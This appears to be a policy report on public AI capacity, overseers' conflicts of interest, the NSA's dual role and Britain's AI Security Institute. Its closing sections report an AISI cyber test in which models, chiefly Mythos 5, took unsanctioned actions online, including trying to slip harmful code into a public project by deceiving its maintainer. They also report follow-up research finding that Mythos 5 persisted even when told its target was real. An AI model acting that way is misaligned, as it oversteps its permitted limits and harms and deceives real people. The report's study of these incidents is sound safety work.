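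The other project is much larger and not public in the same sense. Cosine, a London start-up, is developing a model called Lumen Sovereign for banks, defence companies and other organisations that want to keep their data on their own machines. *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the government gave Cosine 500,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI, and that the venture arm of its Sovereign AI programme has an option to invest in the company. Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* sets out a plan for a model with a trillion weights, of which it uses 49.2 billion for each token. Partners were to get early access in the last quarter of 2026, with a commercial launch in early 2027. Customers will be able to run the model on their own chips, but the plan does not mention publishing the weights.

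The computing award is small for a model of this size. At the speeds assumed earlier for Isambard-AI, 500,000 GPU hours would train it on about 2.4 trillion tokens, whereas DeepSeek trained the somewhat smaller V3 on 14.8 trillion. The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE to build a “sovereign” AI* reported in June that Cosine would build the model from scratch, but the company's schedule describes enlarging a model by adding components and continuing its training, which would take far less computing. Cosine may also have chips from elsewhere. If its accounts stay private, an overseer could learn little from Cosine about true costs.

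| Model | Builder | Size | Openness | Most useful as a yardstick for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss universities and supercomputing centre | 8 and 70 billion weights | Weights, code, data preparation | Respecting data owners' objections |
| OpenEuroLLM | European consortium | Several models planned | Open models | Documentation, smaller European languages |
| UK-LLM | University-led, with Nvidia | Adapted from existing models | Freely available | Service in Welsh |
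| Lumen Sovereign | Private company with public computing | 1 trillion weights planned | No announced plan for open weights | Very little, unless Cosine opens its accounts |

Such projects also vary in their independence. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70% have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Unlike a partner that sells chips, one that sells a competing model has an obvious reason to overstate the cost of a safeguard.

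### The case for a public option

Supporters of public AI usually want more than a yardstick. In a 2019 book, the law professors Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott defined a public option as a service that government guarantees at a controlled price and that can coexist with private ones, as public libraries do with bookshops. Sitaraman's later work with Pascal applies the idea to AI and national security. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued for it on more democratic grounds since 2023. They argue that companies build models to suit their shareholders, and that a public model would give citizens a say in questions such as whether to train on copyrighted work. Companies would then have to offer something at least as good to keep their customers.

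A public option and Shleifer's yardstick put pressure on companies in different ways. In Shleifer's model, the regulator uses the comparison to set a price, and no customer changes supplier. A public option works only if customers can switch to it, so the public model has to be good enough for a hospital or a student to use, and the state or a contractor has to run it as a service. Running that service is level 6, and if customers expect the best models, it also requires level 5. A model built only to prove that something is feasible can be slow, small and almost unused. An overseer mostly needs this kind of model, although much of the support for public AI rests on the benefits of a public option.

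The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* recommends that Britain set up a national laboratory for open-source AI instead of building a rival chatbot, which would be more expensive. Such a laboratory could test safeguards on existing open models and publish what they cost, giving a regulator much of the information it could get from a publicly built model.

### How comparable a public model would be

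The most obvious objection is that public models would lag behind private ones. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions in 2026. A government can therefore easily afford a yardstick that is a few years out of date. That is good enough for checking some claims, since keeping a list of the sources in a training dataset takes much the same work however capable the model is. But an older model is a poor yardstick when the work a safeguard requires depends on what the model can do. Monitoring an agent that works alone for a day is a different job from monitoring a chatbot, and an old public model could not carry out the day's work.

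Shleifer's correction for differences between producers does not help much here. A health programme can estimate how much a harder mix of patients adds to costs because it has thousands of hospitals to compare. There are perhaps half a dozen frontier developers, and they differ in data, chips, customers and methods all at once. An overseer would have to judge case by case which differences matter, as in the example of the monitor. The yardstick can therefore give an overseer reason to question a developer, but it is a poor basis for an automatic rule or a fine.

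Existing open-weight models already provide a yardstick for running costs. Several hosting companies can sell access to the same model, and competition between them reveals roughly what it costs to run, at no expense to the state. But open-weight models are a poor standard for data practices or caution, because their developers seldom publish their training data and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. A public model would have a fairly narrow use, which is to show in full how to train on carefully chosen data and what that costs. Apertus, which has 70 billion weights, already does part of this.

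The objection that applies most directly to overseers is that a body with its own model would be judging its rivals. If its team has put a safeguard's overhead at 8%, it has a reputation to protect when a company produces evidence that the figure is 20%. If the model also has paying users, a harsh report on a competitor brings in business. In Britain, such a conflict could arise without anybody planning it, because the science ministry is responsible for both the AI Security Institute and the programme that may buy shares in Cosine. If it does buy them, a damaging finding about an American model could raise the value of a public investment, even if the testers never thought about it.

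Switzerland avoids most of this because the universities that built Apertus do not supervise AI companies. An overseer can use their results without having a stake in them. Publishing the method also lets a company rerun the experiment and show where it goes wrong, which the private utilities could never do with a dam. The accounts should be equally open. Cosine's 500,000 GPU hours would cost about $1 million at the rental price of $2 an hour. A public team that received such a grant should count it as a cost, along with its engineers' time at the salaries a company would have to pay them.

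## The US National Security Agency: protecting systems and exploiting their flaws

A public body can have a stake in what it judges even if it sells nothing. The US National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense, intercepts foreign communications and also protects the government's most sensitive systems. Since June 2026 it has had the main say over which AI models the US government treats as unusually capable of hacking. Its history is good evidence of what can happen when one organisation both secures a technology and exploits it.

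Suppose the agency finds a flaw in a program that American hospitals and Chinese ministries both use. If it tells the maker, the maker can issue a patch that makes everyone who installs it safer, including the ministries. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, it can use it to read the ministries' files, but the hospitals remain exposed to anyone else who finds it.

Skill at one job helps with the other. People who break into foreign networks learn which mistakes engineers tend to make, and can look for the same mistakes in American systems. People who defend American networks see the methods of foreign hackers, which their colleagues can copy. This overlap is the best argument for keeping the two jobs together, but it is also why outsiders can seldom tell whether a piece of the agency's advice is meant to protect systems or to help the agency break into them.

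### A stronger cipher with a shorter key

In the 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, wanted a single cipher for banks and government offices. IBM submitted a design, and the bureau, which had little expertise in cryptography, asked the NSA to help assess it. The result was the Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977.

Critics were suspicious of two parts of the cipher. One was a set of eight small tables that replace one group of bits with another. The NSA had been involved in designing the tables but had not explained the design, and some people feared that they contained a secret weakness. The other was the key, the secret number that unlocks a message, which seemed short at 56 bits.

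The first suspicion was wrong. Around 1990, the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack that compares how pairs of similar messages change during encryption. DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994, Don Coppersmith of IBM explained that the designers had known of the attack in 1974, had chosen the tables to resist it, and had kept quiet after talking to the NSA.

The second suspicion was right. According to an internal NSA history that the government later declassified, the agency had wanted a key of only 48 bits, IBM had wanted 64, and they compromised on 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key takes:

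- 52 minutes for 48 bits
- 9 days for 56 bits
- 6.5 years for 64 bits

The agency had therefore strengthened the cipher against clever attacks but made it easier to break for anyone with enough computers, and few organisations had more computers than the NSA in the 1970s.

### A random-number generator with a possible master key

Encryption also needs random numbers that nobody can guess. In 2006 NIST published a standard with several methods of generating them, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA's method used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and the standard did not explain where they came from. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible.

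In simplified form, the generator holds a secret number s. It publishes s × Q as its output and uses s × P to make its next secret number. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = d × Q. That person can take one output and calculate

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P,

which gives the next secret number and so all future outputs. The real generator withheld 16 bits of each output, but an attacker could try all 65,536 possibilities in moments.

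In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out a possible trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in a NIST standard. They could not show that anybody had the secret number needed to use it. In 2013 the New York Times reported that documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Reuters then reported that the security company RSA had received $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened anything. NIST dropped the generator in 2014, and the NSA's director of research later wrote that the agency should have stopped supporting it once the possible trapdoor was known.

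A design that gave one agency a master key also helped an intruder. In 2015 the firewall maker Juniper found unauthorised code in its products. Outside researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced Juniper's point Q with another in 2012. If the intruder knew the d that matched the new point, they could read customers' encrypted traffic.

The response at NIST may be the most useful part of the story for AI overseers. NIST, a civilian body, had depended on the NSA's expertise. An expert committee that reviewed the affair in 2014 told NIST that it could keep taking the NSA's advice, but needed to hire enough cryptographers of its own to assess that advice and reject it when necessary.

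### Advice to split the agency, and a merger

After Snowden's leaks, President Obama appointed five outside experts to review American surveillance. In a December 2013 report, they recommended turning the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency within the Department of Defense. They also recommended that different people lead the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, and that the government not undermine encryption standards.

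The government kept a single head for both organisations. In 2016 the NSA also went the opposite way on its internal structure, merging its defensive arm with the arm that intercepts communications. Its leaders argued that attackers and defenders needed each other's knowledge. Critics replied that companies would be less willing to report problems to people who worked alongside the attackers.

The agency set up a Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019, but this did not restore the old separation. According to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026), the directorate works on both intelligence collection and defence. Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says* reports that the agency set up its AI Security Center in 2023 because its director wanted to bring scattered work on AI security together. At a January hearing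 for General Joshua Rudd, now the agency's director, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) still described the job as a "dual hatted role".

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools it had apparently taken from the NSA. The first batch attacked firewalls. eWeek's *Should Leaked Exploits Be Revealed by the NSA?* reports that Cisco had to patch one of the flaws and that another had been fixed in 2011. The researcher Nicholas Weaver argued that the leak changed the balance between the agency's wish to exploit systems and its duty to protect them.

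A more dangerous tool, EternalBlue, followed in April 2017. It exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files, and let an attacker take over a machine without its user clicking on anything. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used it for more than five years, and that some officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and the company issued a patch in March.

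On 12 May 2017, 59 days after the patch, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It locked their files and demanded payment. It disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health service trusts and led to roughly 19,000 cancelled appointments. The US government blamed North Korea.

Many victims had not installed the patch, so earlier disclosure would not have protected all of them, but a patch released five years earlier would have reached far more machines. The case also shows that the risk of keeping a flaw secret depends on the agency's own security, and the agency has reason to overrate that security.

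### How the US government decides whether to report a flaw

The US government has a formal procedure for these decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An "equity" is an agency's interest in the outcome. The process dates from 2010, and the White House published its charter in November 2017, six months after WannaCry.

1. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it. The NSA runs the secretariat.
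2. The secretariat notifies the other members within one working day.
3. Any member with an interest has five working days to agree or object. If someone objects, the agencies have another seven to find a compromise.
4. If they fail, the Equities Review Board decides. It meets monthly, and votes if it cannot reach consensus.
5. A member that still disagrees can take the case to the National Security Council.
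6. If the decision is to disclose, the government tries to tell the maker within seven working days. If it is to keep the flaw, the board reviews the decision every year.

The charter lists ten members: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NSA and Cyber Command take part through the Department of Defense. A White House official chairs the process.

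The charter also lists the criteria members use. They ask how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. They weigh these defensive concerns against the flaw's value for intelligence, police work or military operations, and ask whether another method could serve the same purpose. They also consider American companies' reputations and relations with allies.

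The likelihood that others will find the flaw is hard to judge. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined about 200 exploits in 2017 and estimated that outsiders would discover 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. If that rate held steady, outsiders would know of about a quarter after five years, roughly as long as the NSA reportedly used EternalBlue.

The exceptions are broad. The charter allows agreements with foreign governments and private companies to restrict what agencies may disclose, and part of the list of exceptions is classified. In 2016 the FBI paid a company to unlock the iPhone of a man who had carried out an attack in San Bernardino, California. The FBI said it had nothing to submit because it had bought the use of a tool without the technical details.

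Published figures are sparse. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its own review. The percentage does not show how many flaws it kept secret, and the agency did not say how long it had used the disclosed flaws before reporting them. Fortune (2016) describes an estimate by the researcher Jason Healey, based on interviews and budget documents, that the stockpile held only dozens of flaws. The intelligence agencies later reported that the government's review process disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, of which 29 were new that year and ten had previously been kept secret, but they did not publish how many remained secret.

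### Britain's centre inside GCHQ and Germany's separate office

Britain keeps both jobs in one organisation, GCHQ, its counterpart to the NSA, but gives the defensive work to a public-facing branch. This branch, the National Cyber Security Centre, opened in 2016, advises companies and deals with attacks. Under a procedure that GCHQ published in 2018, the default is to disclose a flaw. A technical panel considers each case, disputed cases go to a board whose chair usually comes from the centre, and the centre's chief executive oversees the system. An independent commissioner who reviews British surveillance can examine the decisions.

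The defenders therefore have more formal influence in Britain than in the United States, but the British system lacks the American board's mix of departments. Trade and health ministers, for example, have no regular vote.

Germany separated the two jobs in 1991. Its Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), a civilian office under the interior ministry, grew out of a unit of the foreign intelligence service. It warns the public about unsafe products and sets security standards. But the ministry is also responsible for the federal police and the domestic intelligence service, which want to use flaws for surveillance. In 2015 the website Netzpolitik published documents indicating that the BSI had helped the police develop software for spying on suspects' computers. A separate office can still come under pressure from a minister who is responsible for both jobs.

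No clean comparison shows which arrangement makes people safer. Agencies that both protect systems and exploit them do disclose serious flaws. The British centre reported one in Windows in 2019 that could have let malware spread much as WannaCry did, and the NSA publicly reported another in January 2020. The BSI can give companies a simpler answer about what will happen to flaws they report, but its staff miss some of what they might learn from people who attack systems for a living.

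### The elliptic-curve seeds

People have also distrusted NSA work that was probably honest. A US standard from 2000 included several elliptic curves for digital signatures, which became some of the most widely used in the world. The formula for the main ones is y² = x³ − 3x + b. The NSA chose b by putting a long number, called a seed, through a scrambling function. This was meant to reassure people, because nobody could pick a convenient b and work backwards to a seed.

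The agency did not explain how it chose the seeds for its curves. If one curve in a million had a weakness that only the NSA knew about, the agency could have tried a million or so seeds and kept one that gave a weak curve. This possibility looked less far-fetched after the revelations about Dual_EC_DRBG. Some engineers preferred other curves, such as Curve25519, whose designer had explained his choices. An NSA employee recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, and people spent years guessing phrases without success. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer.

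In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that an internal model had found the origin of the curve seeds in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random-number generator started from a computer's clock. Generating the seeds this way leaves much less room for a hidden search than choosing them freely would. If the clock counted seconds, a year would offer only about 32 million starting points. Valsorda reproduced the result, which matters because Anthropic supplies the NSA with models and so has an interest in the agency's reputation.

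The innocent explanation therefore came 26 years after the standard. A saved copy of the program and a note of when it ran would have settled the matter in 2000. The agency's other conduct had made its silence look suspicious, and later reassurances could not replace the missing record.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump gave the NSA its role in AI oversight on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order covers only models' hacking abilities. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA to develop classified benchmarks, or standard tests, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

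| Decision | Who makes it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the benchmarks | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with others | Nothing; the tests are classified |
| Whether a model is covered | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials | Nothing required; developers learn the assessment "as appropriate" |
| Early access for up to 30 days | The developer, voluntarily | The existence of the scheme, but not its terms |
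| Which "trusted partners" get the model next | The developer and the government together | No criteria |

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, such as companies that run power grids or banks. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), but Trump rejected it because he did not want to slow American developers. The order also rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

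The position of civilian testers weakened at about the same time. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026) noted reports in May that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should test models. In June, a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that Commerce's testing centre had been told to stop publishing its findings.

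The government met its August deadline for the voluntary framework but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and that the framework was not classified. By early September, the group Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over the secrecy, according to *Federal agencies sued* (Hale, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing those models with foreign governments.

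### Criticism of the NSA's role

The Federation of American Scientists' plan for outside assessors responds to the objection that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it. The order's wording partly supports this objection. Three agencies develop the tests together, but the director makes the final determination.

In the process for software flaws, ten members can vote, the main criteria are public, and a member that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council. For AI models, by contrast, one official decides using secret criteria. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Breaking Defense, points out that a developer can decline to hand over its model but cannot refuse the label.

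Ropes & Gray, a law firm, adds that the criteria will not go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards. It also expects foreign developers to worry about giving unreleased models to an American spy agency. Their reluctance would leave the benchmark weakest where the United States has the least information. The White House has already excluded open-weight models from the scheme, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

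There are reasons to keep some details secret. A public test of whether a model can break into a military network would tell attackers how the network works, and a developer could train its model to score just below a published threshold. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, takes a more favourable view of the order because any later mandatory system would need a government benchmark that can detect dangerous ability. Both points support classified tests, but neither explains why the terms of a voluntary scheme, or the reasons for choosing trusted partners, should also be secret.

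A broader criticism is that the scheme is not voluntary in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points to the export controls on Anthropic's models ten days after the order, and to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. At the government's request, OpenAI limited that model's launch on 26 June to a small group of partners, and the administration reportedly cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the result an involuntary approval system. Just Security argues that open licensing would have required a supporting law.

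These events support the criticism but are weak evidence about the NSA itself, because the Commerce Department imposed the export controls and both events began before the framework existed.

### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for flaws

The order also created a clearinghouse to collect flaws that AI finds, check them and get them fixed. It started work in July as Gold Eagle. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, it is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and CISA, and uses models including Anthropic's Mythos to search for flaws. Reports arrive through a system run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and a joint team of government and industry engineers decides which flaws to fix first.

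Several specialists doubt that the clearinghouse will get enough reports. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris, a longtime specialist in disclosure, argues that the Treasury lacks the relationships with researchers that this work requires, and that the institute has too few analysts. She and others see more value in publicizing patches. The NSA's loss of EternalBlue is a precedent for another risk she raises, that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract thieves.

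Trust is a particular problem because the NSA helped set up the clearinghouse. A company that reports a flaw wants to know whether anyone will exploit it before the patch is ready. The order does not mention the equities process or bar the NSA from using what companies report. A published rule against such use would probably bring in more reports, and the government would lose little by adopting one if it does not intend to exploit the flaws.

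### The NSA's own use of frontier models

The NSA decides which models are dangerous, and it also wants to use them. Defense One reported that its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He did not say which ones it already had. Three days after the executive order, the president had directed national security agencies in a memorandum to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

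The NSA's use of Mythos has moved from defence towards attack. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* reports that the agency first tried the model on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and then began to explore offensive operations. The source for the last step is a Financial Times report. The Decoder's summary of that report, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, adds that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model, though it was unclear whether they took part in live operations. The New York Times reported that the NSA was assessing how well Mythos could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

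The defensive results seem to have been alarming. According to Defense One (2026), Senator Mark Warner recounted hearing from Rudd that Mythos had needed only hours to get into nearly all of "our classified systems". Social media posts turned this into a claim that the model had breached the NSA. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that the journalist who first quoted Warner complained that these posts left out essential context. Warner's remark is second-hand, and nobody has published what the tests involved.

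Even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the June export controls. Keeping a copy of the weights on government computers would have prevented that and cost far less than having the agency build its own model.

### Where the comparison with software flaws holds

Testing a model's hacking ability uses the same skills as hacking with it. Staff who spend 30 days finding the tools and instructions that get the most out of a new model will also know how to use it against a foreign network. The agency must also decide whether to report each flaw the model finds along the way. If it searches Microsoft's software with Mythos and finds another flaw like the one EternalBlue exploited, the equities process should apply as before.

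The process was built to handle far fewer flaws. The government disclosed 39 through it in 2023, whereas the newest models can find thousands. If a model found 3,000 in a month and the board spent five minutes on each, the board would have to meet for 250 hours. The government would have to disclose most flaws automatically and have the board discuss only the few that an agency wants to keep secret.

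AI models also weaken the case for keeping flaws secret. RAND's estimate that others find about 5.7% of stockpiled flaws each year comes from a time when people did the searching. If several companies' models search the same programs, and open-weight models can do the same within months, another country is more likely to find the same flaw soon. The stockpile would then lose value faster, and the risk to American users would grow.

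The closest AI equivalent of a software flaw is a way around a model's safeguards. An agency that finds one can either tell the developer, who can fix it, or keep it secret for its own use. The agency would be especially tempted to keep it secret if the model was Chinese and Chinese officials used it, even if American companies used it too.

### Where the comparison fails

Reporting a software flaw helps defenders, and patching it eventually ends its use in attacks. Releasing a model, by contrast, helps both attackers and defenders, and the NSA can keep using it afterwards. Delaying the release by a month might give hospitals time to patch their systems, give the agency a month's lead over foreign rivals, or both. An outsider who sees only the delay cannot tell which motive was stronger, so the reasons for the decision matter more than they do for a software flaw.

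The agency's own interests are also less balanced with AI models than with software flaws. Keeping a flaw in Windows secret leaves American computers vulnerable too, which gives the agency's defensive staff a strong argument for fixing it. Having early use of a model that others lack does less harm to the agency's own side. The harm falls mainly on excluded companies and on allies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which have no vote in the decision.

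A model is also a general tool. The head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate wants AI to sort through intercepted data, according to Defense One, and the same model can write software or summarise reports. An agency that relies on a developer's model and engineers every day may be slow to report that the model is unsafe, since it could then lose access to the model. Moving the testers into a separate defensive agency, as the 2013 review proposed for the NSA, would help less with models than it would have with software flaws, because the defensive agency would want to use the model too.

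Nobody has shown that the NSA trained Mythos or any other frontier model. Its conflict of interest came from using a company's model, so an overseer can have this problem without level 5 capacity. A civilian institute that trains small models to study backdoors would not have the same conflict, because it has no foreign networks to break into. The NSA's record is therefore only weak evidence against letting it train them.

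## How an overseer can turn into a developer

Besides conflicts of interest like the NSA's, critics of public capacity fear a slower change, in which a testing body gets computers and engineers for good reasons and ends up making models of its own. Nobody has to plan this, because each step can look sensible to the people who take it:

1. Staff look for new uses for their equipment. An institute has a large share of a supercomputer for its busy periods. In quiet ones its engineers propose projects to fill the machine, since ministers can easily cut an idle allocation.
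2. Other departments ask for the models. Once the institute has adapted a good model for its own work, the health service or the police want it too.
3. The budget comes to depend on products. A service that thousands of officials use every day is easier to defend to a finance ministry than testing is.
4. The institute has to judge its own systems. Its testers now report to the same director as the builders, and a bad result could close the service that pays for both.

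| Step | Closest case so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New uses for equipment | AISI went from assessing risks to developing safeguards as well | Wider remit observed, move into building predicted |
| Requests from other departments | The NSA went from testing Mythos on its own systems to exploring its use in attacks | Observed, but with a company's model |
| Budget depends on products | The Tennessee Valley Authority lives on electricity sales | Observed in electricity, predicted for AI |
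| Judging its own systems | The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted and licensed reactors until Congress abolished it in 1974 | Observed in nuclear power, predicted for AI |

There is little evidence for the first step. In March 2025, AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* described work that went beyond risk assessment to conducting and funding research on safety measures. That is still safety work. Spare equipment does not explain the broader role, because demand for time on Britain's public computers is high.

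Other departments come to AISI for help, but so far they seem to want studies rather than models. In February 2026 AISI published a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI speeds up common tasks. AISI says its partners also include the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the national security community, which are probably the most likely to want a model of their own one day.

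Demand for state-controlled AI extends to civilian services. Giacomelli (2026), in *After DSIT, Britain's next AI test is sovereignty*, argues that Britain needs operational control of the AI behind them. A government that agreed would look for a public body with the right engineers, and AISI has more of them than most. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise AISI not to lead the public sector's adoption of AI. Their advice suggests that giving AISI that role is plausible, but not that a minister has proposed it.

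No AI overseer is known to have taken all four steps. If each step had a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all four would happen about 6% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, and it leaves out a shorter route in which a minister tells a testing body to build models.

### Britain's taskforce moved from building to testing

In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, to build national capability in large AI models and help public services use them safely. The government compared it to the taskforce that had secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. The Foundation Model Taskforce's purpose later changed so thoroughly that Longterm Wiki now describes the £100 million as more than any other country was then putting into AI safety.

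The change took about six months. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. He was a technology investor who had recently called for a slower race to build powerful AI. According to AISI, the science ministry had just one AI researcher when he arrived. The government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers.

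The founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that governments need to understand AI better before they can make effective policy on it, and promised evidence and technical tools for governance. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* put testing first among the institute's core functions, followed by safety research. The ministry kept the taskforce's other jobs, which were finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British capability.

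Britain returned to the idea of building models in 2025, this time under the name "sovereign AI". A government-commissioned plan that January proposed a unit to enlarge the country's stake in frontier AI, and the government later promised this Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million. The unit mainly backs companies, so even the planned national model would come from a private developer, Cosine.

| Body | Began | Stated purpose | Public money |
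|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Taskforce | April 2023 | Build national capability and spread safe use | £100 million to start |
| AI Safety Institute, now AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Test advanced models and research their safety | £66 million a year at present |
| Sovereign AI Unit | 2025 | Enlarge Britain's stake in frontier AI | Up to £500 million |

Funding for national capability has kept growing. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* puts the 2026 plan at £1.1 billion, almost 17 times AISI's annual budget.

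### What kept testing and building apart

Cost was probably one reason. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so one comparable run would have taken most of the taskforce's money.

AISI's dependence on companies' goodwill probably also discouraged it from becoming a developer. If it started building a rival model, companies would be less willing to give it access to their unreleased ones. A legal right of access would weaken this restraint, since companies would have to share their models even if AISI built its own.

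People who want British models can also take their requests to the Sovereign AI Unit instead of AISI. A minister who wants a national model, for example, can fund a company through the unit rather than ask AISI to build one.

These barriers are not very strong. No statute prevents AISI from building models. Both bodies began in the same ministry and have dedicated time on the same public computers. Some of the people also overlap. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office says that, as adviser, Leung supported work on the public sector, national security and economic growth.

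Britain shows that technical capacity does not inevitably lead an overseer to build its own models. AISI has had skilled engineers and a large computer under three prime ministers without becoming a state developer. But this is only one case, and a recent one. It also suggests that political decisions matter more than gradual drift in whether an overseer becomes a developer, and a later government could reverse those decisions.

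The American request to withhold new models from AISI may have increased the temptation to build one. Testers who lose access have less to do and a new reason to want a model that no foreign government can withhold. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing after access had returned, suggest that AISI should rely less on early testing and take up research on verification. AISI's own plans point towards work on standards. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to help the industry write them and says it is not seeking to impose requirements.

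### The July 2026 incident

An overseer can endanger outsiders long before it trains a frontier model. The AISI test in which models acted against real people was level 2 work. AISI was testing other companies' models and, as far as public accounts show, held none of their weights.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models. In ten of those runs, a model took unsanctioned action on the internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The other five models stayed within the test in all 44 of their runs.

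In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the people involved into accepting it, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but admitted that the margin of safety had sometimes been narrow and had depended on people's vigilance.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour. The team found the problem through general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for monitoring the test itself as it ran. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

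The test also had design faults. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do online, and in some runs faulty instructions made the task look impossible within the rules. That explains only part of the behaviour, since the model also overstepped in some runs where it had everything it needed.

Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected the year's incidents were stunts to show off the developers' products. That suspicion is less convincing for AISI, which has no product to sell and had to admit its own mistakes. A frightening result might help its budget, but GitHub, where much of the activity took place, confirmed that the agents had broken its rules.

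### What the follow-up found

In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined why the model had done this. The researchers recreated the incident in a simulation, starting just before Mythos 5 acted against the software maintainer. Agents on long tasks work partly from summaries of what they have done so far, and the researchers added up to 16 corrections to Mythos 5's summary. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

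With all 16 corrections, Mythos 5 still continued or prepared further action in all 25 runs, but when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that this would harm a real person. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Its justifications were often poor. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI tools as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although plenty of real programmers use them.

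In the second part of the study, the researchers checked whether the problem went beyond one incident. They created 100 simulated scenarios, each with a cyber challenge and a clear target, and ran eight models through them two to five times. They counted the runs in which a model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
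| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
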